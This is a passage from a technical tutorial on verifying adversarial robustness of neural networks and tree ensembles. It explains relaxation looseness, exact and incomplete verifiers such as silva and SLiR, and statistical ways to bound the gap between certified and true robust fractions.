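Splitting helps only if the verifier keeps track of correlations. Interval arithmetic doesn't, so even when x ≥ y, it bounds x − y and y separately between 0 and 1, and the bound on their sum is still 2.

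Interval bounds tighten if we cut the region into smaller boxes. With squares of side h, the upper bound on max(x, y) falls to 1 + h. Four squares give 1.5, which the triangle relaxation achieves without splitting. A hundred squares give 1.1, which narrowly fails to certify the input with c = 1.1, but 121 squares are enough. This is easy with two features, but cutting each of d features into k pieces produces kᵈ boxes. Complete verifiers for larger networks therefore often use branch-and-bound to split on unstable ReLUs instead.

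### Unstable ReLUs and accumulated error

The triangle is tallest where v = 0. Its height there is

u|l|/(u + |l|),

and this is the most by which the relaxation can overstate that ReLU's output. For l = −1 and u = 1 it is 0.5, which accounts for the entire error in the max(x, y) example. For l = −0.01 and u = 1 it is less than 0.01. So an unstable ReLU does the most damage when its input range extends well to both sides of zero. Enlarging the region widens these ranges and also makes more ReLUs unstable, so the bounds tend to get worse quickly as ε grows.

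Errors also accumulate over layers, because the bounds computed for one layer determine the relaxation of the next. In Singh and colleagues' network, a and b are outputs of ReLUs, so a + b can't be negative, and its true range is 0 to 2. But the zonotope's parallel lines allow small negative values of a and b, so its range for a + b is −1 to 3. The next ReLU is actually stable, but the verifier has to treat it as unstable and add another error, so the lower bound on the margin drops from 1 to 0.25.

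Some precision can be lost in describing the inputs, before the network is analyzed. Singh and colleagues wanted to prove that a network gives the same label to an image rotated by any angle up to a limit. As the angle changes, all the pixels change together, so the rotated images form a curve in the space of possible images. A box around this curve lets every pixel vary independently, so it also contains many images that are not rotations of the original. They found that enclosing the whole range of angles at once was too imprecise, so they divided it into smaller ranges and verified each one.

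Even a complete verifier can't make up for this kind of loss if it receives only the box, because it might find a genuine counterexample there that is not a rotated image. The contest benchmark built from rewordings of a sentence has the same limitation, since most points in the box around the rewordings don't correspond to any sentence.

### Activation functions other than ReLU

Many current networks use smooth activation functions, such as GELU in the language model BERT. A verifier can still use linear bounds if it can find one line above the function and one below it over the interval [l, u]. Zhang and colleagues derived rules by hand for the S-shaped functions tanh, sigmoid and arctan. Each new function would normally need its own rules, especially if the verifier also optimises the slopes of the lines.

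Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, present a more general method called SLiR. For a function f and any slope m, it computes

b(m) = the largest value of f(v) − mv for v between l and u.

The line mv + b(m) is then never below f on the interval. Using the smallest value instead of the largest gives a line that is never above f. For the ReLU with l = −1, u = 1 and m = 1/2, these are the two lines the zonotope used. Every slope gives a sound bound, so an optimiser can change the slopes freely.

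For some functions, including tanh and sigmoid, a formula gives b(m) directly. For others, SLiR first encloses f between two curves made of straight segments. It does this only once, before optimising the slopes, and the only information it requires about f is how steep f can be.

Kern and colleagues tested SLiR on MNIST networks, with 100 images per network and ε = 8/255. The table shows how many images each verifier certified after optimising the slopes. The PGD column shows the number of images for which the attack found no counterexample, which is an upper bound on how many can be certified.

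| Activation function | Not refuted by PGD | α-CROWN | SLiR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 70 | 75 |
| Swish | 86 | 47 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 6 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 9 | 86 |
| AtanSq | 88 | 3 | 25 |

The difference is smallest for GELU, for which α-CROWN has a purpose-built relaxation. For an activation function without one, α-CROWN splits the function into simpler operations and relaxes each. Mish, for example, is v·tanh(ln(1 + eᵛ)), so one activation becomes several operations, which act like extra layers and add error and computing time. α-CROWN took 16,172 seconds on the Mish network, compared with 6,213 for SLiR.

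Breaking a function into steps can also lose correlations. The activation function LiSHT, v·tanh(v), is never negative because its two factors always have the same sign. If v lies between −1 and 1 and a verifier bounds each factor separately with intervals, the product appears to range from about −0.76 to 0.76, although its true minimum is 0.

A better relaxation doesn't always certify more images. On a LiSHT network trained on CIFAR-10, with ε = 1/255, neither verifier certified any of the 100 images, although PGD found no counterexample for 56 of them.

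### Why a small loss can cost many certificates

If a verifier's lower bound on the smallest margin is too low by the same amount δ for every input, it certifies only the inputs whose true smallest margin is greater than δ. The gap is therefore the share of inputs whose smallest margin is positive but no greater than δ.

In the max(x, y) example, the five safe inputs have smallest margins of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.1. The triangle relaxation, with δ = 0.5, fails to certify the first two, and intervals, with δ = 1, fail to certify the first four.

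How many stable inputs a given δ leaves uncertified depends on their margins. If the smallest margins of 1,000 stable inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a loss of 0.5 leaves 5% of them uncertified. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the same loss leaves 50% uncertified. The size of δ means little without the margins, since multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten would make both ten times larger without changing any label.

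In practice δ varies from input to input, and an input is certified only if its smallest margin exceeds its own loss. Increasing ε makes certification harder because it reduces the margin and usually increases the loss.

The toy network shows both effects. For ε between 0.05 and 0.4, its smallest margin and the two lower bounds are

- true minimum: 0.8 − 2ε
- linear bounds: 0.85 − 3ε
- intervals, with the scores bounded separately: 0.8 − 4ε

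The network is stable at this test point for every ε below 0.4. Linear bounds can prove this only up to about 0.28, and intervals only up to 0.2. At ε = 0.3 the true margin is 0.2, but the linear bound is −0.05, so the verifier cannot certify the point. If many test inputs have similar margins at the chosen ε, the verifier will certify none of them.

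## How are tree ensembles over-approximated, and how large is the gap there?

Unlike a ReLU network, a decision tree only compares features with thresholds. A box describes the outcome of such comparisons exactly, so a verifier loses no precision within a single tree. It loses precision when it adds up the trees, because the bound that is fastest to compute sums each tree's worst case, even though different trees may have different worst-case inputs.

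### Each leaf is a box

To find each leaf's box, the verifier walks down from the root, whose box is the whole input space. Each comparison moves one end of one interval. Suppose a node's box lets x₁ run from 0 to 1, and the node compares x₁ with 0.5. Then the left child's box has 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.5, and the right child's has 0.5 < x₁ ≤ 1. Every input ends up in exactly one leaf, so the leaves' boxes fill the input space without overlapping.

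A leaf is reachable if its box shares at least one point with the region. If the region is also a box, the verifier can check for overlap one feature at a time. Each reachable leaf has at least one input in the region that leads to it, so a single tree produces no spurious labels and is stable exactly when all its reachable leaves give the same label.

Chen and colleagues' linear-time method for single trees finds the exact radius within which the tree is stable by taking the smallest distance to any leaf with a different label. For example, to move the point (0.45, 0.4) into a leaf that requires x₁ above 0.5 and x₂ at most 0.3, x₁ has to rise by just over 0.05 and x₂ has to fall by 0.1. The distance in the l-infinity norm is the larger of these changes, 0.1. The method keeps one box of d intervals and undoes each change to it on the way back up the tree, because storing a separate box at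 each of n nodes would take time proportional to n·d.

### Adding up the worst leaves

Now suppose an ensemble adds up one number per tree, and the expected label is safe as long as the sum stays positive. (If the expected label is the negative one, we can flip all the signs.) Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, bound the sum by minimising each tree separately:

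min (f₁ + … + f_K) ≥ min f₁ + … + min f_K,

where f₁ to f_K are the values of the K trees and every minimum is over the region. The inequality holds because, at whichever input the sum is lowest, each tree still returns at least its own minimum. To compute the right-hand side, the verifier picks the reachable leaf with the lowest value in each tree and adds up these values. This takes time proportional to the total number of leaves.

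The bound can be loose because there may be no single input that reaches the worst leaf of every tree. Suppose one tree returns +2 if x is at most 0.5 and −1 otherwise, while another returns −1 if x is at most 0.5 and +2 otherwise. Their sum is +1 for every x. If the region runs from 0.4 to 0.6, both leaves of each tree are reachable, and the worst leaf of each holds −1. The bound is therefore −2, even though reaching both of those leaves would require x to be both above 0.5 and at most 0.5. As a result, the verifier can't certify the region.

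These errors add up. With fifty copies of this pair, the sum is always +50 and the bound is −100.

If the region runs from 0.1 to 0.3 instead, each tree has one reachable leaf, and the bound is exactly +1. A tree with a single reachable leaf adds no error, much like a stable ReLU in a network. The bound can be loose only if two different trees have thresholds on the same feature inside the region. Otherwise, at most one tree depends on each feature within the region, so a single input can reach every tree's worst leaf. A larger ε brings more thresholds inside the region, so the bound tends to get looser.

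Boosted ensembles for more than two labels usually have a separate group of trees for each label. To compare two labels, Chen and colleagues combine the two groups and flip the signs of the leaf values in one of them, so that the sum over all the trees is the difference between the two labels' scores.

Each leaf in a random forest typically holds a score for every label, so a verifier can lose precision even within one tree. Suppose a tree has two reachable leaves. In the first, label A scores 0.5 and label B scores 0.4. In the second, A scores 0.3 and B scores 0.1. A leads by 0.1 in the first leaf and 0.2 in the second. If the verifier bounds the labels separately, it gets at least 0.3 for A and at most 0.4 for B, which would allow B to lead by 0.1. Subtracting the scores within each leaf before computing the bounds avoids this, just as subtracting the last layer's weights does in a network.

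### Merging compatible leaves

A tighter bound would consider only combinations of leaves that a single input in the region can reach. Chen and colleagues can check this pair by pair, even for hundreds of leaves, because the inputs that reach a leaf form a box, and if every two boxes in a collection overlap, all of them share a point. On each feature, the boxes are intervals that overlap in pairs, so the largest lower end lies below the smallest upper end, and the values in between belong to all the intervals. Choosing such a value for each feature gives a point that lies in every box. Discs don't have this property, since three discs can overlap in pairs without all sharing a point.

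The verifier therefore only needs to check which pairs of leaves overlap. An exact check searches for the worst combination of mutually overlapping leaves, one from each tree, which still takes exponential time in general. For K trees with n leaves each and d features, Chen and colleagues bound the time by the smaller of nᴷ and (2Kn)ᵈ, up to a constant factor. The second expression is polynomial in the size of the ensemble when d is fixed, so exact checking is feasible even for an ensemble with many trees if it uses only two or three features.

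For larger problems, their method merges the trees in small groups. Within each group, it lists every combination of overlapping leaves and treats each one as a leaf of a single bigger tree. The new leaf's box is the intersection of the old leaves' boxes, and its value is the sum of their values. The method then adds up the worst leaf values of the merged trees to get a bound. It can merge these trees again to tighten the bound, which is exact once only one tree remains. Every intermediate bound is sound, so the user can stop at any stage.

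Merging the two trees in the example gives two leaves, one for x up to 0.5 and one for x above 0.5, both with value +1. The combinations with values −2 and +4 disappear because their boxes don't overlap. But if the verifier first grouped each of these trees with a tree that uses some other feature, it wouldn't eliminate those combinations until a later round merged the two groups.

### Splitting the region until the answer is exact

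Ranzato and Zanella's tool silva splits the region instead of merging the trees. It starts with the whole region as one box, goes through the trees in turn, and compares the labels' score intervals on each box. It stops splitting a box if only the expected label is still possible, and ends the search with a counterexample if it can rule that label out. Otherwise, it splits the box along the leaves of the current tree and continues with the next tree on each piece.

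In the two-tree example, the first tree splits the region at 0.5. Each piece then lies inside a single leaf of each tree, so the sum is +1 on both pieces and silva certifies the region.

Once silva has gone through all the trees, every box that it kept splitting lies inside a single leaf of each tree. Each tree then contributes known scores, so the intervals shrink to exact numbers and nothing remains undecided. Ranzato and Zanella prove that the procedure is complete under two conditions:

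- The abstract domain must represent every split exactly. Boxes do this for comparisons of one feature with a threshold. A split such as x₁ − x₂ ≤ 3 cuts a box diagonally, so it calls for a different domain, such as octagons, which also record bounds on sums and differences of two features.
- The abstract value must describe the region exactly. A box does this for the l-infinity norm. If the region is a round ball, the box around it also contains inputs outside the ball, and silva might report one of those as a counterexample.

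The theorem puts no useful limit on the running time, because the number of boxes can grow as fast as the number of combinations of leaves. To find counterexamples sooner, silva first examines the boxes that look most likely to contain one. This doesn't help on a stable input, because silva has to check every box before it can certify the input.

### Ensembles that are easy to check exactly

Exact checking is fast for ensembles of stumps, which are trees that make a single comparison. Andriushchenko and Hein group the stumps by feature. The stumps that use one feature add up to a step function of that feature, so the verifier can sort their thresholds, compute the height of each step with a running total, and take the lowest step inside the region. In an l-infinity region, each feature can take its worst value regardless of the others, so adding up these minima gives the ensemble's exact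 minimum. For T stumps, the check takes O(T log T) time, most of it for sorting. The two trees in the example are both stumps on x, and their sum is +1 everywhere.

Grouping tightens the bound only slightly on many ensembles of stumps, because the sum of worst leaves is already close to the exact value. On eight two-label tasks with normally trained stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein found that this sum left at most 2.1% of the test inputs uncertified even though they were robust, and on five tasks it certified every robust input.

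Deeper trees can't be grouped this way, since each tree may use several features. In *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2023) instead train ensembles in which conflicts between trees can't occur. They call an ensemble "large-spread" if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are always more than 2ε apart. The region is only 2ε wide in each feature, so it can't contain two trees' thresholds on the same feature, and the worst leaves are always compatible.

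Their example of an ensemble without this property has three trees that vote, with thresholds of 10, 12 and 17 on one feature. The test point has the value 11, and an attacker can change it by up to 2. One tree votes wrongly only if the value drops to 10 or less, and another only if it rises above 12. The attacker cannot move the value past the third tree's threshold. No value fools both of the first two trees, so at least two of the three always vote correctly. But a verifier that only counted the trees an attacker can fool would count two out of three and fail to certify the point.

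In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to ensembles that add up their trees' values. They prove that, for l-infinity regions, the sum of worst leaves is exact on every large-spread ensemble, so an exact check takes only linear time. To train such ensembles, they modify LightGBM, a popular library for boosted trees, so that once a tree has used a threshold, later trees can't use a different threshold on the same feature that is too close to it.

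This restriction can reduce accuracy. In their 2023 tests, Calzavara and colleagues compared ordinary and large-spread forests of 101 trees with a maximum depth of 6. Both were 99% accurate at telling a 2 from a 6 in MNIST. With ε = 0.015, the large-spread forest was robust on 94% of those images, and the ordinary one on between 62% and 72%. On REWEMA, a malware dataset, the large-spread forest was more robust (88% compared with 78%) but less accurate (88% compared with 98%).

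The easy cases depend on the l-infinity norm. If the attacker has a total budget to divide among the features, the worst leaves may be compatible, but reaching them all may exceed the budget. Calzavara and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that the problem then remains NP-hard even if every tree is a stump with its own feature. In their construction, switching on stump i uses just under sᵢ of the budget and raises the ensemble's score by sᵢ. With a budget of G and a target score of G, the attack succeeds only if some of the numbers sᵢ add up to exactly G. Finding such a subset is a classic NP-hard problem.

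### Gaps measured in 2019

Andriushchenko and Hein measured the gap by running both the sum of worst leaves and an exact solver on the same boosted trees. The solver uses Kantchelian and colleagues' mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Here, those variables record the path through each tree.

The table converts their error rates into fractions. The first three columns of numbers are for normally trained trees of depth 4, and the last is for trees of the same depth that they trained by minimising the loss under the sum-of-worst-leaves bound. All features run from 0 to 1, and gaps are in percentage points.

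| Task | True fraction | Certified fraction | Gap | Gap at depth 8 | Gap if trained on the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, ε = 0.3 | 19.0% | 18.2% | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Diabetes, ε = 0.05 | 44.8% | 38.3% | 6.5 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| cod-rna, ε = 0.025 | 58.4% | 52.9% | 5.5 | 12.3 | 0.1 |
| MNIST 1 or 5, ε = 0.3 | 9.3% | 4.0% | 5.3 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| MNIST 2 or 6, ε = 0.3 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 10.4 | 4.8 | 0.3 |
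| Sandals or sneakers, ε = 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Speed limit 100 or roadworks sign, ε = 8/255 | 94.0% | 93.9% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Speed limit 30 or 70 sign, ε = 8/255 | 68.6% | 67.4% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Two of these rows need caution. For cod-rna, a genetics dataset, the paper's main results list 37.6% as the exact robust error, which would make the gap 9.5 points. Its results by depth list 37.6% as the error under an attack and 41.6% as the exact error, and the table uses 41.6%. For MNIST 2 or 6, the attack and the exact solver both give an error of 89.6%. That could be correct, but on the same task the attack's error was 4.5 points below the exact error for trees of depth 2 and 17 points below it for depth 8. If the exact figure is also a misprint, the gap is smaller than 10.4 points, because the attack already shows that at most 10.4% of the images are robust.

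The gap can be small in percentage points even when the bound misses a large share of the robust images. On MNIST 1 or 5, the gap is 5.3 points, but the bound certifies fewer than half of the robust images. On the shoes, the gap could not have exceeded 0.2 points, because hardly any of the images are robust.

The number of thresholds per feature helps explain the differences. The cod-rna ensemble has 150 trees with up to 15 comparisons each, so it has up to 2,250 thresholds for only 8 features, or about 280 per feature. If they were spread evenly, the 0.05-wide region would contain about 14 thresholds on every feature, so many conflicts would be possible.

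In the MNIST 2-or-6 ensemble, nearly all the thresholds are very close to 0 or 1. Most pixel values are too, so a change of 0.3 moves them across many thresholds. The trees trained on the bound mostly have thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7, which such a change can't make a fully black or white pixel cross. More of these trees therefore have only one reachable leaf, which leaves less room for error in the bound.

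For the trees trained on the bound, the gap is at most 0.5 points on these eight tasks, but it is larger on tasks with ten labels and deeper trees. On the full MNIST dataset, with trees up to 30 levels deep and ε = 0.3, the true fraction was 87.5% and the certified fraction was 84.2%. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the true fraction was 76.8% and the certified fraction was 74.1% with ε = 0.1. The exact solver took 5.5 days to check the whole MNIST test set, while computing the bound took 4.6 seconds.

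Chen and colleagues measured a radius instead of a fraction. For each input, they looked for the largest ε their merging method could certify, and compared the average with the average exact radius from the MILP. On nine datasets, the average certified radius was 0.66 to 1.00 times the exact average for normally trained boosted trees, and 0.70 to 1.00 times for trees from an earlier robust training method. For the slowest datasets, the exact averages come from only 50 inputs.

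The gap between the stable and certified fractions at a given ε is the share of inputs for which ε falls between the certified and exact radii, so it can't be calculated from the ratio of the radii alone. For example, an input with an exact radius of 0.030 and a certified radius of 0.024 counts towards the gap at ε = 0.027, but not at 0.020, where the verifier certifies it, or at 0.040, where it isn't stable. Even with a ratio of 0.95, the gap could be large if many inputs have an exact radius just above ε.

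The same experiments show that relaxing the MILP to a linear program works badly for trees. On MNIST, with robustly trained trees, the average exact radius was 0.264, and the exact solver took 615 seconds per image. Merging gave an average lower bound of 0.253 in 12.6 seconds, while the linear program gave 0.019 in 515 seconds. Linear programs are among the tighter relaxations for neural networks, but in a tree ensemble the relaxation lets an input go partly left and partly right at a comparison, which discards much of the information in the tree.

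### Exact verifiers that run out of time

silva's gap comes only from timeouts, at least for l-infinity regions and ordinary splits. In Ranzato and Zanella's tests on MNIST, where each pixel could change by one brightness step, silva decided every image for all the forests of 5 or 25 trees within a limit of one second per image. For a forest of 50 trees with a maximum depth of 50, they report that 35.3% ± 2.1 of the images were stable. silva had therefore certified 33.2% and left 4.2% undecided, so the gap was at most 4.2 points.

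More time can narrow this range considerably. With a limit of 60 seconds per image, the robust fraction for a boosted ensemble of 150 trees of depth 10 was 92.2% ± 0.4. VoTE, an earlier verifier by Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani that also divides the input space into smaller and smaller boxes, didn't finish the same task within seven hours.

Ranzato and Zanella also compared the two tools on smaller ensembles, trained separately with the same settings. Accuracy was almost the same, but the robust fractions differed by up to 3.6 points. Ranzato and Zanella couldn't explain the difference without examining VoTE's code closely. If one of the tools has a bug, its "exact" figures are off by more than many of the gaps in the table. If the difference comes from retraining, even a correct figure for one forest is a poor guide to another trained with the same settings.

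The undecided inputs can be much harder than the rest. On Sensorless, a dataset of electric motor measurements, silva checked a boosted ensemble of 25 trees of depth 7. It decided 99.79% of the inputs in under 30 seconds each, but 0.08% took more than five minutes, and the slowest took about 23 minutes.

In the 2023 tests by Calzavara and colleagues, extra time stopped helping altogether. They ran silva on the ordinary forest of 101 trees that distinguishes a 2 from a 6, with about 4,200 test images:

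| Time limit per image | Undecided images |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 434 |
| 1 minute | 190 |
| 2 minutes | 168 |
| 3 minutes | 166 |
| 10 minutes | 166 |

The gap for this forest was therefore at most about 10 points with the shortest time limit and 4 points with the longest. Memory was also a constraint, since silva left 342 images undecided when it had 4 GB instead of 100 GB and ten minutes per image. Checking the large-spread forest took less than a second per image and used less than 1 GB of memory.

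### Larger ensembles and recent measurements

Whether exact checking is feasible depends on more than the ensemble's size. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports MILP verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, which depended largely on the dataset and grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees seemed easier to verify than random forests, but the two also differed in depth and number of trees. In Ranzato and Zanella's results, neither type was consistently easier to verify. With 50 trees of depth 10, silva needed one second for the MNIST test set with boosted trees and over an hour with a random forest, while on Sensorless it was faster with random forests.

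MILP solvers can handle some very large ensembles. Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, search for "glitches", places where a small, steady increase in one feature makes the output jump up and back down, or the reverse. Deciding whether an ensemble has a glitch is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, but their tool solved most cases within about an hour and a half, for ensembles of up to 1,000 trees of depth 8. Each run checks the whole model, whereas measuring a certified fraction on a test set requires a separate check for every input. At an hour and a half each, 10,000 inputs would take more than a year and a half.

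A more recent comparison of a fast certifier with an exact solver concerns recourse, which is whether a person rejected by a model, for example for a loan, could get approved through a change they could realistically make. Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) point out in *CERBO* that the sum of worst leaves is useless here because it bounds the score of the worst such change, and the options include changing nothing, which leaves the person rejected.

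Their certifier therefore picks part of the region tree by tree. At each tree, it chooses one side of the first comparison, shrinks the box to that side, and adds the worst value still reachable there to a running total. Later trees can only use leaves that overlap the shrunken box, which rules out many incompatible combinations. If the final total is positive, every allowed change that leads into the final box gets the person approved. The method can miss recourse because it never revisits its choice of side.

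Hossain and colleagues tested the certifier on ensembles of 100 trees of depth 8 that they had trained to offer recourse. An exact solver found that 79% of the rejected people had recourse. The certifier proved it for 57%, a gap of 22 percentage points. A heuristic search found recourse for 77%.

Unlike robustness, recourse can be proved by a successful search, because the changed input shows that approval is possible. The 22 points also depend on how this certifier commits to boxes, so they are not an estimate of the robustness gap on similar ensembles.

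The difference was also large on ordinary models that were not trained for recourse. Hossain and colleagues ran both methods on ensembles of up to 1,000 trees built with XGBoost and LightGBM. Depending on the dataset and the budget for changes, the search found recourse for 9% to 73% of the rejected people, and the certifier proved it for 0.1% to 23%.

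## How can the gap be estimated when the true fraction is unknown?

An exact solver could finish on most of the tree ensembles in the last section, so we could measure the gap by subtraction. On many larger models, exact solvers leave too many inputs undecided to do this. We can still bound the true fraction from both sides, then narrow the range by running the slow tools on a random sample.

### Certifying, attacking and reporting both ends

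Take N test points. The verifier certifies C of them, an attack refutes R by finding a counterexample for each, and the remaining U stay undecided. Then

C/N ≤ true fraction ≤ 1 − R/N.

The gap is at most U/N, the width of this bracket, because any robust input the verifier failed to certify must be among the undecided ones. When the property is robustness, a test point the model misclassifies counts as refuted, since the point itself is a counterexample.

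Suppose that out of 1,000 points, the verifier certifies 620, the attack refutes 250, and 130 remain undecided. The true fraction is then between 62% and 75%, and the gap is at most 13 percentage points. Ranzato and Zanella report an interval of this kind for silva.

Maleki and colleagues define the same quantities in terms of false negatives, which are robust inputs that the verifier fails to certify:

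- true robust accuracy = (certified inputs + false negatives) / all inputs
- empirical robust accuracy = certified inputs / all inputs

The gap is therefore the share of false negatives, which the verifier can't distinguish from inputs that aren't robust. The word "empirical" can be misleading here, because Maleki and colleagues use it for the lower bound, while many other papers use it for accuracy under attack, which is an upper bound.

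Running the fastest tools first saves a lot of time. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a typical sequence. It first checks that the network labels the unaltered image correctly, then runs AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. Images on which every attack fails go to interval bounds, CROWN, α-CROWN and finally α,β-CROWN, with a 400-second limit on its branch-and-bound search. Each tool runs only on the images that the earlier ones left undecided. In Maleki and colleagues' cascade of LP and SDP, LP certified 42% of the images on Grad-NN at ε = 0.1. Only the other 58% needed SDP, so the average time per image fell from 329 minutes to 191.

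The upper end of the bracket is valid only if the counterexamples are valid. Earlier editions of the verification contest let a counterexample violate the constraints by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then prove a property while another claimed to refute it with an input just outside the region. Since 2026, the contest has required the input to lie exactly inside the region.

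### How a weak attack inflates the gap

If an attack misses counterexamples, R is too small and the upper end of the bracket is too high. The gap then looks larger than it is, because some of the undecided inputs aren't robust.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, measured this effect with a complete verifier that determined whether each MNIST test image was robust for several networks. On one network, with ε = 0.4, an earlier LP-based verifier had certified 37.5% of the images, and the PGD attack failed to refute 60.8%. Those two figures alone would allow a gap of up to 23.3 points. The true fraction was 51.0%, so the gap was 13.5 points, and the other 9.8 points were non-robust images that the attack had failed to refute.

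PGD did much better on a network of the same design with ε = 0.1, where it missed counterexamples for only about 0.3% of the images. Tjeng and colleagues also found that PGD was far more likely to miss counterexamples when the nearest one was close to ε away from the image, probably because the region within ε of the image may then contain counterexamples only in a small area near its edge.

PGD misses some adversarial examples simply because its loss function is zero, which may leave no gradient to follow. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) reports that correcting for this and two similar problems changed accuracy under attack by 0.58 to 1.61 points. On one CIFAR-10 network, the corrected accuracy was within 0.46 points of the certified accuracy.

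Running the same attack for longer doesn't always help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, ran AutoAttack and two versions of PGD on 10,000 MNIST images, with 500 restarts for each version of PGD. For one network, they certified 6,746 images and refuted 2,271. The network mislabelled another 367. The remaining 616 were undecided, so the true fraction is between 67.5% and 73.6%.

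They then built an attack that searches over combinations of active and inactive ReLUs instead of moving through the input space. It uses a verifier's lower bounds to discard combinations that can't contain a counterexample and concentrates on those with the most negative bounds. This attack refuted 32 of the 616 images, which lowered the upper end of the bracket to 73.3%. None of the six other attacks they tried refuted more than three. On another MNIST network, the new attack refuted 20 of the 47 undecided images, so the share of undecided inputs that are unsafe can differ a lot between models.

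### Why a timeout counts as undecided

A timeout leaves an input undecided, even if the verifier would have found the answer with more time. With a limit of 1,200 seconds per image for the main solve, Tjeng and colleagues' verifier certified 69.2% of the MNIST test images for one network, refuted 14.4%, and timed out on the rest. An earlier, incomplete verifier had already certified 372 of the images that timed out, so counting timeouts as failures would have been wrong for those images. Adding them to the certified images raises the lower bound on the true fraction from 69.2% to 72.9%.

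Leaving timeouts out of the calculation is also a mistake if the result is meant to be a lower bound. In the example with 1,000 points, the verifier certified 620 of the 870 decided points, or 71.3%, but the true fraction could be as low as 62%. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which checks the robustness of small parts of networks, gives its percentages for decided cases only, to compare methods fairly. The effect is small there because the timeout rates in its main results were between 1% and 5%, but it is not small in the example, where 13% of points were undecided.

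### Running a complete verifier on a sample

A complete verifier might need 1,000 seconds for each of the 130 undecided points, or 36 hours in all. We can instead run the verifier on a random sample of 50. Suppose it proves that 30 are robust, finds counterexamples for 15, and times out on 5.

Between 30 and 35 of the 50 (60% to 70%) are then robust. At the same rate, 78 to 91 of all 130 undecided points would be robust. The gap of the original verifier is therefore about 7.8 to 9.1 percentage points, and the true fraction is about 69.8% to 71.1%.

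These figures still have sampling error, because another 50 points would have given slightly different counts. If p is the robust share of a sample of n points, the standard error of the estimated gap is

(U/N) · √( p(1 − p)/n · (U − n)/(U − 1) ).

The last fraction reduces the error when the sample covers much of the undecided set, and the error vanishes if we check all of it. For n = 50 and U = 130, the standard error is 0.71 points at p = 0.6 and 0.66 points at p = 0.7. Extending each end by 1.96 standard errors gives a range for the gap of about 6.4 to 10.4 points, with roughly 95% confidence. The true fraction on these 1,000 points would then be between 68.4% and 72.4%.

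Part of the improvement requires no statistical inference. Thirty undecided points in the sample are now certified and 15 are refuted, so the true fraction must be between 65% and 73.5%.

The estimate is reliable only if the sampled points are typical of all the undecided points, and those that the complete verifier finishes quickly may not be. Suppose 60 of the 130 undecided points are easy for the verifier and 50 of those are robust, while only 28 of the 70 hard ones are. The gap is then 7.8 points, but someone who sampled only easy points would find that about 83% were robust and estimate the gap at 10.8 points.

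The bias can also go the other way. Complete verifiers such as silva can stop early on an unsafe input but not on a safe one, so the inputs they finish quickly may be mostly unsafe. Dropping the five timeouts from the sample can introduce the same bias, because it assumes that the timeouts resemble the other 45 inputs.

We can sample easy and hard points separately if we weight each group by its size. Without the weights, the estimate can be far off. Ladner and colleagues describe a contest benchmark that deliberately includes many hard cases. For each of six networks, it contains ten images, three of which had timed out in an earlier run on the full test set. Timeouts made up only 1.3% to 14.3% of the full test sets, so the share of benchmark images that a tool certifies is a poor estimate of the share it would certify on ordinary images.

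### From the test set to the population

So far, the true fraction has meant the share of these 1,000 points. We usually want the fraction for the population they came from, such as all the images the classifier will receive. Estimating that from the 1,000 points also introduces sampling error, which would remain even if the verifier were perfect.

If the test points are drawn independently from the population, the number of certified points follows a binomial distribution. *Some uses of the binomial distribution* (Hsu, 2023) gives the standard deviation of a test error rate as √(θ(1 − θ)/m), where θ is the population rate and m is the number of test points. The same formula applies to a certified fraction. For a fraction near 62% and 1,000 test points, the standard deviation is about 1.5 percentage points.

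For a guarantee, a one-sided confidence limit is more useful. We look for the population fraction q at which 620 or more certified points out of 1,000 would occur only 5% of the time:

P(at least 620 certified out of 1,000, if the population fraction is q) = 0.05.

The solution is q ≈ 59.4%, so we can be 95% confident that the verifier would certify at least 59.4% of the population. The true fraction is at least as large as the certified fraction, so the same lower bound applies to it. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, argues that researchers should routinely report bounds of this kind when they test classifiers.

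The same calculation for the 250 refuted points gives an upper limit of about 77.2% on the true fraction. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so both hold with at least 90% confidence. Together they widen the bracket from 62%–75% to 59.4%–77.2%. More test points would shrink the added width, but only a better verifier or attack would shrink the original gap of 13 percentage points.

Both kinds of sampling add uncertainty to an estimate of the gap for the population. At the lower estimate of 7.8 percentage points, sampling the test points contributes a standard error of 0.85 percentage points, and sampling 50 undecided points contributes 0.71. Their squares add, so the combined standard error is about 1.1 percentage points.

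The limit assumes that the test inputs are independent. A thousand frames from ten videos provide much less information than a thousand unrelated images, so the limit would be too optimistic. It would also be too optimistic if someone had picked the network or tuned the verifier based on its results on the same test set. The limit doesn't cover a population that changes after the test.

A small test set can add more uncertainty than the verifier's imprecision. On Grad-NN at ε = 0.15, SDP and PGD together settled every image, so the true robust fraction of the test set was 84%. All of Maleki and colleagues' percentages are even numbers, which suggests that they used 50 images. If so, 42 of the 50 were robust, and the 95% lower confidence limit for the robust fraction of the population is about 73%.

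### Radii and slack

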